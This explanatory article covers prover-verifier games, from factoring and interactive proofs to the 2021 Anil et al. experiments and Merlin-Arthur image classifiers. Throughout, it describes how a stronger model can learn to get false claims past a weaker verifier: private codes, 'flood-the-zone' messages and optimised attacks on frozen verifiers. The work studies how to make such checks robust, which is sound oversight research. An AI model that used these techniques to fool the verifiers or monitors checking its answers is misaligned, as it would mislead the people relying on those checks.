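# Prover-verifier games: training a weak verifier to check a stronger model's answers

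## Why a weak verifier can check what it cannot solve

A prover-verifier game trains two AI models together so that the weaker one learns to judge the stronger one's answers. The stronger model, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it, and the weaker model, the verifier, reads the argument and accepts or rejects the answer. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting its answers accepted, and on some questions the prover can do that only by arguing for something false. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, taking the two roles from a branch of theoretical computer science that dates from the 1980s. Ideally, the verifier becomes hard to fool, and the prover, when it is right, learns to give arguments that a less capable reader can check.

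A model may give its user an answer the user could not have produced, and the user must still decide whether to accept it. Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 preprints written largely by an unreleased model. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly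 serious ones. He worried about the majority of results, which had no Lean proof.

A machine check also covers only the statement that somebody fed to the machine. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the paper it came with, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. (Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution, just not the one in the paper.)

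### Finding and checking

A weak verifier has a chance at all because finding an answer can cost far more than checking it. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalled a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. He was sure he could try every divisor up to the square root, about 90, in the time allowed. But he spent the first minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. (Somebody who divides by the primes in order succeeds at the twenty-third, which is 83.) The trick he had missed was to write 8,051 as a difference of two squares:

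8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Now suppose somebody hands the student a slip of paper that reads "83 × 97". With one multiplication, the student can confirm that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The student doesn't need to know how the writer found the two numbers or whether the writer is honest. The number 8,053 is prime, so a student who does the multiplication will reject every slip offered as proof that it is composite. But after rejecting one slip, the student still doesn't know whether a correct one exists.

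The gap between factoring a number and checking its factors grows as the numbers get larger. Pomerance mentions a 129-digit number that a 1970s magazine column estimated would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. It was factored in 1994 with a better algorithm. A computer can check the result in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, but mathematicians believe it is hard because they have searched for a long time without finding a fast method.

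### Completeness and soundness

The student accepts a slip if it shows two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is the number in question. This is a good rule because it is complete, meaning that some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted. Let *x* be the question, *P*(*x*) the message that a prover *P* sends about it, and *V*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) the verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

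- Completeness: there is a prover *P* such that *V*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) = 1 for every *x* where the claim is true.
- Soundness: for every prover *P*, and every *x* where the claim is false, *V*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) = 0.

Soundness is much harder to establish than completeness because it has to hold for every prover, including ones nobody has encountered yet, while completeness requires only that there is one good prover.

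Each property is easy to get without the other. A student who rejects every slip unread is sound but useless. Another student might multiply only the last digits. This rule is complete, since real factors always pass. But it also accepts the slip "71 × 113" for 8,053, because the actual product, 8,023, ends in 3 too.

Anil and colleagues define completeness and soundness using two standard measures from machine learning, recall and precision. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Completeness means that some prover can bring recall to 100 percent, and soundness means that no prover can bring precision below 100 percent. Together the two properties make up checkability, which depends on the verifier. For example, a mathematician can check some claims from a short argument that a schoolchild may not be able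 to follow.

These definitions allow no mistakes. Computer scientists usually work with a looser version, because a verifier that tosses coins can be unlucky. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give it with two error probabilities, ε_c for completeness and ε_s for soundness:

- If the claim is true, the verifier accepts the intended prover's argument with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
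- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

They also require that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1, which excludes pure guessing. A verifier that ignores the argument and accepts with some fixed probability *p* has ε_c = 1 − *p* and ε_s = *p*, which sum to exactly 1. A common choice is one third for each error, as in Rao's lecture notes (*Lecture 18*, 2024). The verifier can reduce both errors by repeating the whole procedure with fresh coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) noted in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that enough repetition makes the error negligible. Three runs reduce an error of one third to 7/27, about 26 percent, and the error falls exponentially with the number of runs.

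### One message or a conversation

The slip of paper is a proof in a single message. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof of this kind, a short message that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps in the check grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The prover can take any amount of time to find the message.

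In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) proposed the interactive proof, a broader kind of proof than one that can be "written down in a book". They compared it to a proof "explained in class", where listeners can stop the lecturer to ask questions, whereas the writer of a book has to answer every possible question in advance.

Asking questions does not by itself extend what a verifier can check. The reason, given in Rao's notes, is that if the questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can predict them, write down the entire conversation and send it as one message. The verifier then only has to check that the transcript is correct and would have convinced it, so the protocol can handle only problems in NP.

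Randomness can help a weak verifier check a prover's claim. In a number theory example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier tosses coins in secret and turns each toss into a puzzle that the prover can decode only if its claim is true. A prover with a false claim has to guess, and its chance of guessing twenty tosses correctly in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier has to trust only its own coins, and doesn't need to know how the prover works. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that by asking questions and tossing coins, a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly those proofs that a machine could generate with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the machine took.

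The 2021 game has one message and no questions, so Anil and colleagues place it closest to NP.

### When training supplies the checking rule

In every case so far, a person wrote the verifier's rule, and anyone can inspect it and prove theorems about it. Most questions people ask an AI model come with no such rule. Hammond and Adam-Day use the example of checking whether a program satisfies an English description of what it should do. They assume it is impractical to turn the description into the kind of formal specification that conventional checking tools need.

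Their verifier, like that of Anil and colleagues, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. It learns its rule from questions with ground-truth labels, the known correct answers used in training to determine whether a solution is right. What it learns is expected to carry over to questions without labels. Larger recent models are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded responses more likely.

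What such a verifier learns depends heavily on the prover it trains with. An entirely honest prover, for example, writes factors on a factoring slip when they exist and leaves the slip blank when they do not. A verifier trained on those slips can score 100 percent with the rule "accept anything with writing on it" or with the last-digit rule. Both rules soon fail against a prover that has an incentive to lie, so the game gives the prover one.

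Once both players adapt to each other, the result of training depends on where they stop adapting. Two kinds of stopping point from game theory matter here. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, anticipating the follower's best reply, and the follower then makes that reply.

A small example shows how the two differ. Take 100 numbers, 50 composite and 50 prime. The prover always claims that the number is composite. It either looks for factors and sends any that exist, or sends a blank message. The verifier either multiplies the numbers in the message or rejects the claim without reading it. The verifier earns a point for each correct verdict, and the prover earns a point for each acceptance. In each cell of the table, the verifier's points come first.

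| | Prover looks for factors | Prover sends blank slips |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier multiplies** | 100, 50 | 50, 0 |
| **Verifier rejects unread** | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |

The top left cell is a Nash equilibrium, since either player would lose points by changing strategy alone. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium, because the verifier gains nothing by multiplying if the prover sends only blank slips, and the prover gains nothing by looking for factors if the verifier never reads the slips. The players are stuck there at 50 and 0, although both would prefer the top left cell. Anil and colleagues describe the same trap in their own game, with a verifier that ignores the prover.

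Let the verifier lead, and the trap disappears. If it commits to multiplying, the prover's best reply is to look for factors, and the verifier gets 100. If it commits to rejecting unread, it gets 50 whatever the prover does. It therefore commits to multiplying, and the top left cell is the only verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. (Other orders of play fail in other ways, as the 2021 analysis found.)

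The verifier-first order also suggests how to test a trained verifier, whose soundness nobody can prove by inspecting its millions of parameters. Anil and colleagues freeze the verifier after training, so that it is committed to its strategy, and then attack it in two ways. One attack continues training the prover against the frozen verifier. The other adjusts the prover's message directly, by numerical optimisation, to make acceptance as likely as possible. They argue that high accuracy during training is not enough, because the verifier may have learned to spot an accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes along with false claims, instead of checking the argument. The attacks can expose this because the further optimisation does not reward keeping that feature.

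A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof. It covers only the provers and search methods that people tried, for as long as they tried them. Anil and colleagues grant that there may still be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find, and a more capable prover might find them.

Ordinary training does not aim at soundness either. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that it usually minimises the average error over a sample of questions, while safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one false argument in a thousand. Its average error is low, but a prover that can write 5,000 independent drafts and submit the best one will get a falsehood accepted more than 99 times in 100. Repeating the check, which helped the verifier with the coins, does not help here, because the mistake is in the learned rule, and a network that accepts a certain false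 argument once will probably accept it again on the tenth reading. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strong theorems behind these methods keep their strength in cryptography but not when the parties are machine-learning systems, and that nobody should treat the methods in their present form as a guarantee of safety.

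## The 2021 game between two small networks

Anil and colleagues tested their game on two small tasks, one of which ran on a laptop. A person could write a correct checking rule for either task in a few minutes. The experiments were meant to show whether two networks with partly opposed goals would find such a rule by themselves. Before running them, the researchers had to decide which player should commit to a strategy first, because most possible orders of play reward the wrong behaviour.

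### The two losses

In the general form of the game, the prover sees a yes-or-no question *x* and sends a message *z*. The verifier sees both and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss, a number that measures how far the verdicts fall short of what that network is meant to achieve. Let *y* be the true answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let *p*_v(*y* | *x*, *z*) be the probability that the verifier gives to the answer *y*. The losses are averages, written E, over questions and messages:

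- Verifier's loss: L_v = E[ −ln *p*_v(*y* | *x*, *z*) ]
- Prover's loss: L_p = E[ −ln *p*_v(1 | *x*, *z*) ]

The formulas differ in one symbol. The verifier's loss depends on the probability it gives to the true answer, and the prover's loss depends on the probability of "yes", whatever the truth is. Here is what each player pays on a single question:

| Verifier's probability of "yes" | Answer is "yes": verifier pays | Answer is "yes": prover pays | Answer is "no": verifier pays | Answer is "no": prover pays |
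|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

When the answer is "yes", the two players always have the same loss, so they cooperate, and the prover does best by sending the clearest proof it can find. When the answer is "no", a high probability of "yes" lowers the prover's loss and raises the verifier's, so they compete. Anil and colleagues connect the cooperation with recall, because the prover has to supply good proofs of true claims, and the competition with precision, because the prover has to keep testing the verifier with bad proofs.

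One network does both jobs, and nothing in its instructions mentions honesty or deception. It argues for "yes" every time, and the question determines whether that makes it helpful or sneaky. (In the later language-model version, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, describe, the prover receives an explicit role.)

The logarithm also gives a player a stronger training signal when it is doing badly. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change lowers the loss fastest. With this loss, the size of the push on the verifier's output is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to the answer that the player's loss rewards. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the prover's push is only 0.05. If the verifier gives it 0.02, the push is 0.98. A prover whose false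 claims keep failing therefore gets nearly the maximum push towards more convincing ones, as a test of soundness requires.

### Eight orders of play

A strategy in this game is a complete setting of a network's weights, which determines how the network responds to every possible question. The prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy, and the instance (a particular question with its true answer) is revealed, but the order can vary. If the players choose at the same time, the instance can be revealed before or after they do. If they choose in turn, either can go first, and the instance can be revealed before, between or after their choices. This gives eight versions of the game.

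For each version, Anil and colleagues asked whether a protocol must be an equilibrium to be complete and sound, and whether being an equilibrium is enough to make it so. If equilibrium is necessary, every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, so training that reaches one can stay there. If it is sufficient, every equilibrium is complete and sound, so training can't settle on a bad protocol. They assumed throughout that the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule available to it.

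| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
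| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier explains half of the table. If the verifier can choose its weights after it receives the question and the answer, it needs neither the prover nor a method for checking answers. For the number 8,051 it can adopt the rule "always say yes", and for 8,053 the rule "always say no". Each rule is correct for its own number but fails on the other. The verifier therefore has to commit to its weights before it receives the question, or training gives it no incentive to learn to check answers.

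When both players choose together, they face a coordination problem, the same trap of blank and unread slips as in the factoring example. The log loss makes this trap harder to leave than the points in the factoring table did. If half the questions have the answer "yes", a verifier that ignores every message does best to say "yes" with probability one half, which gives the prover a loss of 0.69 per question. The prover is better off in this trap than under a perfect protocol, where its loss would be zero on true claims but unlimited on false ones, because −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches 0.

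### Why a prover that moves first floods the zone

When the prover moves first, its preference for an uninformed verifier determines the outcome. Anil and colleagues proved this with a small example. The verifier has to guess a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the prover argues that it is 1. The prover can either send the true bit or send the symbol 2 every time. The verifier sees only this message and gives the best answer it can.

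If the prover sends the bit, the verifier uses it and is always right. The prover's loss is then −ln 1 = 0 when the bit is 1, but −ln 0, which is infinite, when the bit is 0. If the prover always sends 2, the verifier gets no information about the bit and answers "yes" with probability one half. The prover's loss is then −ln ½ = ln 2, about 0.69, in both cases. (The original proof gives this loss as 1 because it uses base-2 logarithms.) A prover that can anticipate the verifier's response will therefore send 2.

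Partial honesty doesn't pay either. Suppose that the prover's message is right some fixed share of the time and the verifier trusts it to exactly that degree:

| How often the message is right | Verifier's probability of "yes" | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 or 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 100% | 1 or 0 | Unlimited |

In every row the verifier says "yes" with an average probability of one half, because half the bits are 1 and the prover can't shift a well-informed verifier's average. The prover can only spread the probabilities around that average, which raises its expected log loss. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it by 1.61. If the prover's loss were simply the probability of rejection, it would average one half in every row, and the prover would have no incentive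 to hide the truth or to reveal it.

Anil and colleagues named this failure "flood-the-zone" after the media tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people can no longer tell what is true. In a coordination problem, the two players might land on a good protocol by luck, and it would then be stable. Flood-the-zone is different because a prover that leads will abandon a good protocol even if it starts with one.

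### Why the verifier should commit first

In both orders of play without a failure, the verifier chooses before the prover does and before the instance is chosen. The proof that every equilibrium of these games is a good protocol starts by assuming that the verifier has committed to a flawed rule.

1. If the rule is incomplete, there is a true claim that no message can get accepted. The verifier's loss on that claim is above zero.
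2. If the rule is unsound, there is a false claim that the verifier would accept with the right message. The prover chooses after the verifier, so it sends that message, and the verifier's loss is again above zero.
3. By assumption, a complete and sound rule was available. If the verifier had committed to it, the prover's best reply would have been to send correct proofs of true claims, and the verifier's loss would have been exactly zero.
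4. The flawed rule was therefore not the verifier's best commitment, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

Conversely, when the protocol is already complete and sound, the verifier's loss is zero and can't fall further. The prover already gets every true claim accepted, and no message it could send would get a false one accepted, so neither network can do better by changing its strategy.

In a Nash equilibrium, the third step fails because the verifier compares its possible rules with the prover's messages held fixed. If those messages are empty, switching to the complete and sound rule produces no proofs, since the prover doesn't get to respond. The short argument still works, so every good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are bad. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and the experiments rely on this.

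The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the verifier can represent a flawless rule. For factoring, that rule is multiplication, but nobody knows whether a small network could represent such a rule for the questions people would most like a verifier to handle, and the theorem doesn't help settle this. Hammond and Adam-Day later proved that the equivalence can fail if the verifier may use randomness and make occasional errors. The theorem also describes where training should end up, but doesn't show that training will get there.

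### The binary erasure channel, step by step

To study how training gets there, Anil and colleagues used a task simple enough to solve on paper. It is based on the binary erasure channel, a standard model in information theory in which each bit either arrives intact or is lost. In the game, the prover sees a bit and tries to convince the verifier that it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which is "1", "0" or one of several blank symbols. The prover cannot send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send a blank.

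In the good protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier accepts "1" and rejects everything else. A prover whose bit is 0 can't send "1", so it can't get the verifier to accept.

Because the blanks are interchangeable, the proof treats them as one symbol. Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and *b* the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. The rest of the time it sends a blank. With both bits equally likely, the share of blanks that come from a 1 is

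(1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)),

and a verifier that has caught up with the prover will say "yes" to a blank with that probability. Take a prover that starts with *a* = *b* = 0.5. Training then moves both players in a loop:

1. The verifier learns that "1" always means 1 and "0" always means 0. Blanks are a toss-up, so it gives them one half.
2. A prover holding a 1 gets almost certain acceptance by sending "1" and only even odds with a blank, so *a* rises.
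3. A prover holding a 0 gets almost certain rejection by sending "0" and even odds with a blank, so *b* falls.
4. More of the blanks now come from 0s. At *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, for example, only 22 percent of them come from a 1, and the verifier lowers its probability to match.
5. A blank is now a worse choice for a prover holding a 1, so *a* rises further. At *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.1, a blank has about a 1 percent chance of acceptance.

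The loop stops when *a* reaches 1 and the verifier treats every blank as a 0. Anil and colleagues proved that simultaneous training reaches this protocol whenever the prover starts with a nonzero probability of sending each allowed message. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so its rule is always up to date. It also adds a term to the verifier's loss that keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm would become infinite.

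Training on the same task fails if the prover leads. In the loop above, each update to the prover treats the verifier's current rule as fixed. A leading prover also accounts for the verifier's reaction, and every "1" it sends makes the verifier less likely to accept a blank. With a smoothing strength of 0.05 in the verifier's loss, the prover's average loss is 1.57 under the good protocol and 0.69 if it sends only blanks. The gradient on *a* changes sign, and gradient descent leads the prover to send blanks for both bits. The result for the verifier-first orders is only local, meaning that training converges to the good protocol if it starts close enough to it.

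This game is a helpful model of how honesty can arise when nobody is rewarded for it, but the result depends heavily on the ban on sending "1" for a 0. The ban gives the players a proof that no liar can forge, so the verifier only has to discover which symbol serves as that proof. In a written argument, by contrast, a false step can contain the same kinds of words as a true one.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

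The experiment with this task used 16 symbols. The prover had two hidden layers and the verifier had one. The verifier received five updates for each prover update. The verifier soon learned that "0" means 0, and it had learned the full protocol by around 400 training steps.

For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a second verifier with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". Such a pair can reach perfect accuracy with any private code. For example, the prover could send the seventh symbol whenever the answer is 1 and the eighth whenever it is 0. The verifier would only have to learn the code, and both symbols are blanks that a dishonest prover could send just as easily.

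To test whether the verifiers were checking the provers' messages or just reading the answer from a code, the researchers froze both verifiers and ran the two attacks on them. They trained each prover for another 500 steps solely to get a "yes" from its verifier. They also optimised the message directly, starting from the prover's own message, with up to 300 steps of L-BFGS, a method that estimates how the slope is changing so that it can take better steps than plain gradient descent.

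The attacks correspond to the two orders of play that have no failure. Training the prover against a frozen verifier matches the order verifier, prover, instance, because the prover has to find one strategy for all questions. Optimising a message for one known question matches the order verifier, instance, prover. A verifier that withstands both attacks behaves, as far as they can test, like the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

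On the binary erasure channel, the verifier trained in the prover-verifier game had a recall and precision of 1.0 under both attacks. The verifier trained cooperatively also had a recall of 1.0, but its precision was 0.0.

That last number is specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. It is labeled "precision" in the column headings of the original results, but the captions use "specificity". Precision in the usual sense would be 0.5, not zero, for a verifier that accepts everything when half the claims are true. Read as specificity, the scores mean that the attacks never got a false claim past one verifier and always got it past the other.

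The perfect score is less impressive for two reasons. The task has only one false case, the bit 0, which leaves little room for a score between 0 and 1. Anil and colleagues also kept training until the verifier had learned the good protocol, and they used recall and precision of 1 under attack as the condition for stopping. The result does show that training can produce a sound verifier in this task, in line with the theorem.

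### FindThePlus

In the other task, FindThePlus, the verifier can look at an image. Each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels that contains exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high. The plus is either red or blue, and the prover always argues that it is blue. (One passage of the original text swaps the colours, which makes no difference to the game.) A plus of this size fits into the grid in 64 places.

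The prover is a small image-recognition network that receives the whole image and sends the verifier 32 numbers. The verifier can use these numbers only to aim four windows, each of which magnifies part of the image by a factor of two. A final layer adds up the pixels in the windows with learned weights and gives a verdict. This verifier needs the plus to appear in about the same place in a window each time, so it depends on the prover's numbers to position the windows. But the pixels in the windows come from the image, and the prover can't alter them.

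Under these rules, the networks learned a protocol that people can follow. When the plus was blue, the prover sent its coordinates, and one of the windows consistently showed a blue plus in the same position across images. When the plus was red, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

| FindThePlus, verifier frozen | Trained in the game: recall | Trained in the game: "precision" | Trained with a cooperative prover: recall | Trained with a cooperative prover: "precision" |
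|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by further training of the prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack by optimising the message | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The cooperative result is more surprising because this prover could not write "yes" or "no" in its message. It could only point to a location, but locations can serve as a code. The windows may even slide off the edge of the image, where the verifier receives only padding, so a pair could learn to use a window off one edge to mean "blue". Anil and colleagues do not report what their cooperative pair settled on, but whatever it was, an attacker could imitate it for every red plus.

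The score of 0.99 is from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs that Anil and colleagues trained from different random starting points. The verifier's performance under attack fluctuated throughout training, so a typical verifier from the same procedure may well have done worse, but we can't tell from the published figures by how much. Still, this selection can hardly explain the whole gap between 0.99 and 0.0. The comparison is good evidence that a prover with a reason to lie makes the verifier learn a different and much better rule, though we can't infer much from it about how reliably this happens.

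Before the game started, the researchers also briefly trained the prover to classify the images itself, up to about 80 percent accuracy, so that its first messages would be related to the answer. This made the verifier less likely to begin by ignoring them and fall into the coordination problem. Training the prover until it mastered the task made the results worse, which the researchers tentatively linked to a known tendency of networks to discard detail late in training. They say these measures helped with speed and consistency but were not essential to success.

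### Looking for one equilibrium and testing for another

In theory, the better target is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, but the experiments targeted a Nash equilibrium because it takes less computation. A leader has to know how the follower will respond to each small change in the leader's rule. In the usual method, which Hammond and Adam-Day describe, the prover learns faster than the verifier, and each update to the verifier includes a correction for the prover's response. Computing the correction involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is infeasible for a large network.

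Anil and colleagues instead let the two networks take turns with ordinary updates. Every equilibrium they wanted is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could search for a Nash equilibrium and then use the attacks on the frozen verifier to find out whether it was one they wanted. The attacks are part of the method because the training procedure alone does not prevent a bad equilibrium, and a verifier that nobody has attacked could be in one.

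The tasks also differed in how often each network was updated. On the binary erasure channel, the verifier received five updates for each prover update. In FindThePlus, the prover received more updates per turn, up to 15, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 percent for 20 steps in a row. In the experiments, this helped turn nearly robust protocols into fully robust ones late in training. Updating the prover faster than the verifier is also closer to the game in which the verifier leads, so the practice is consistent with the theorem.

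### What two toy tasks leave open

In both tasks, the researchers knew the right checking rule in advance and could see whether the verifier had found it. Anil and colleagues suggest that an interesting next step would be to try problems with no known checking protocol. Those are the problems where a learned verifier would be worth having, but their results give no evidence about whether training would produce one.

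The verifier's weakness was also artificial. A 10 × 10 image is easy to process, and the verifier needed help only because its designers restricted what it could do with the image. Anil and colleagues expect that harder problems would make such restrictions unnecessary. One example is picking out of a long list the numbers that add up to a given total. A small network could not search through all the combinations, but it could add up the numbers it receives. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

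The small scale makes the attacks easier than they would be with written arguments. With 16 symbols, an attacker can try every possible message. In FindThePlus, the message consists of 32 adjustable numbers, and the optimiser can adjust them using the gradient of the verifier's verdict. An argument in English consists of separate words, so it has no such gradient, and there are far more possible arguments than anyone could try. A failed attack on a verifier of text is therefore weaker evidence that no convincing lie exists.

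The protocol in FindThePlus was also easy for people to read, but the verifier's design ensured this because the prover's message could only control where the verifier's window was placed. Anil and colleagues suggest that verifiers built to resemble human perception could lead provers to give proofs that people can interpret, but they ran no tests with human readers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, describe the early work as limited to yes-or-no tasks in which the only goal was to train provers that give convincing proofs of "yes". A "no" from the verifier means that the prover failed to convince it, which is informative only if the prover would have found a proof if one existed. The 2021 prover also always defends "yes", but a user who asks for the solution to an equation wants the prover to choose among countless possible answers.

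The theory also doesn't cover training that stops a little short of an equilibrium, as it generally does with real networks. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches an equilibrium could behave unexpectedly, and they call for more work on approximate equilibria. Kirchner and colleagues, who call the 2021 experiments "toy experimental settings", proved a version of the verifier-first theorem with looser conditions on the losses. They add that there is still no formal guarantee that neural networks can find such an equilibrium efficiently.

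## Image classifiers with one honest and one hostile helper

The theorem behind the 2021 game assumes that a flawless checking rule exists and that training reaches it. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) drop both assumptions in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. They start from error rates measurable on test data, so their result also applies to a system that is far from equilibrium. But they ask a narrower question, which is whether the evidence the verifier received points to the answer.

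The system sorts images into classes. The verifier, called Arthur, is a neural network that sees only a few pixels of each image. Two provers choose which pixels he sees but can't alter them. Merlin, the helpful prover, selects pixels that lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana, the hostile prover, selects pixels that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which prover made the selection and may answer "don't know".

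Arthur is weak because it sees only part of each image, not because it reasons poorly. The researchers train it on complete images before the game begins. A good result here is therefore little evidence about whether a weak model can check a stronger model's reasoning.

The design offers an explanation of Arthur's prediction, since a person can look at Merlin's selection and know that Arthur saw nothing else. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this property "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. The guarantee is incomplete, however, because Merlin sees the whole image and its choice of pixels can carry information that the pixels themselves lack.

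### How a helpful prover and a verifier cheat

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how the private codes used by cooperative pairs in the 2021 game would look in text. The selector sends a comma as its "explanation" for one class and a full stop for the other.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the same trick with boats and islands. Suppose there are 100 photos of each. Every photo shows sea and sky, but only the boat photos show a hull and only the island photos show a palm tree. Completeness is the share of photos that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's pixels. Soundness is the share for which Morgana's pixels don't make Arthur name the wrong class.

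| Stage | Merlin sends (boat / island) | Arthur's rule | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin alone | Sea / sky | Sea means boat, sky means island | 100% | No Morgana yet |
| Morgana joins | Sea / sky | The same | 100% | 0% |
| Arthur adapts | Sea / sky | "Don't know" to both | 0% | 100% |
| Merlin adapts | Hull / palm tree | Hull means boat, palm tree means island, otherwise "don't know" | 100% | 100% |

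Morgana breaks the code by sending the sky from a boat photo and the sea from an island photo. It can't break the last rule, because no boat photo has a palm tree in it. The third step depends on the "don't know" answer. If Arthur had to name a class for every patch, Morgana could fool it on at least half the photos, whichever classes Arthur assigned to sea and sky.

The same cheating appears in real training. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur on the handwritten digits 1 to 5 from MNIST, a standard image collection. They compared how well the class could be inferred from Merlin choosing certain pixels with how well it could be inferred from an image merely containing them. With Merlin alone, Arthur's error stayed low even when the pixels carried little information about the digit. With Morgana present and soundness above 95 percent, the measured cheating fell to zero. Arthur's error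 then rose when the selections were very small, as it should when they reveal too little of the image.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed another remedy, which adds an adversary that tries to predict the class from everything the selector left out. A selector that sends only punctuation then loses, because it leaves all the informative words to the adversary. But Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a set of four film reviews for which this remedy fails. The selector includes the word "The" as a private signal that reverses the meaning of "good" or "bad", and the adversary can do no better than chance on the remaining text.

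### What completeness and soundness guarantee

In the bound that Wäldchen and colleagues proved, "precision" has a different meaning from the one used so far. The precision of a selection is the probability that an image containing the same pixels belongs to the same class as the image they came from. In the example, a patch of sea has a precision of one half and a palm tree has a precision of 1. Let Pr(*M*) be the average over Merlin's selections. Then

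Pr(*M*) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/*B*).

- ε_c is the completeness error: how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's pixels, in whichever class this happens more.
- ε_s is the soundness error: how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, again in the worse of the two classes.
- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. Consider only images that contain a selection Merlin uses successfully for some class. α compares how often Morgana gets Arthur to name that class when it is wrong with how often Merlin does so when it is right, and takes the lower ratio of the two classes.
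- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation. It measures how much more tightly a set of features clusters in a few images of one class than it does in the other.

The theorem covers two classes and assumes that every image has one definite class. At least 1 − ε_c of the boat photos contain a selection that Merlin can use to get a boat accepted. If many island photos also contained such a selection, Morgana could send it to Arthur and fool him. So when soundness is high and Morgana is good at finding these selections, few island photos contain one. The selections as a group therefore indicate a boat, and κ limits how much less informative a single selection can be than the group.

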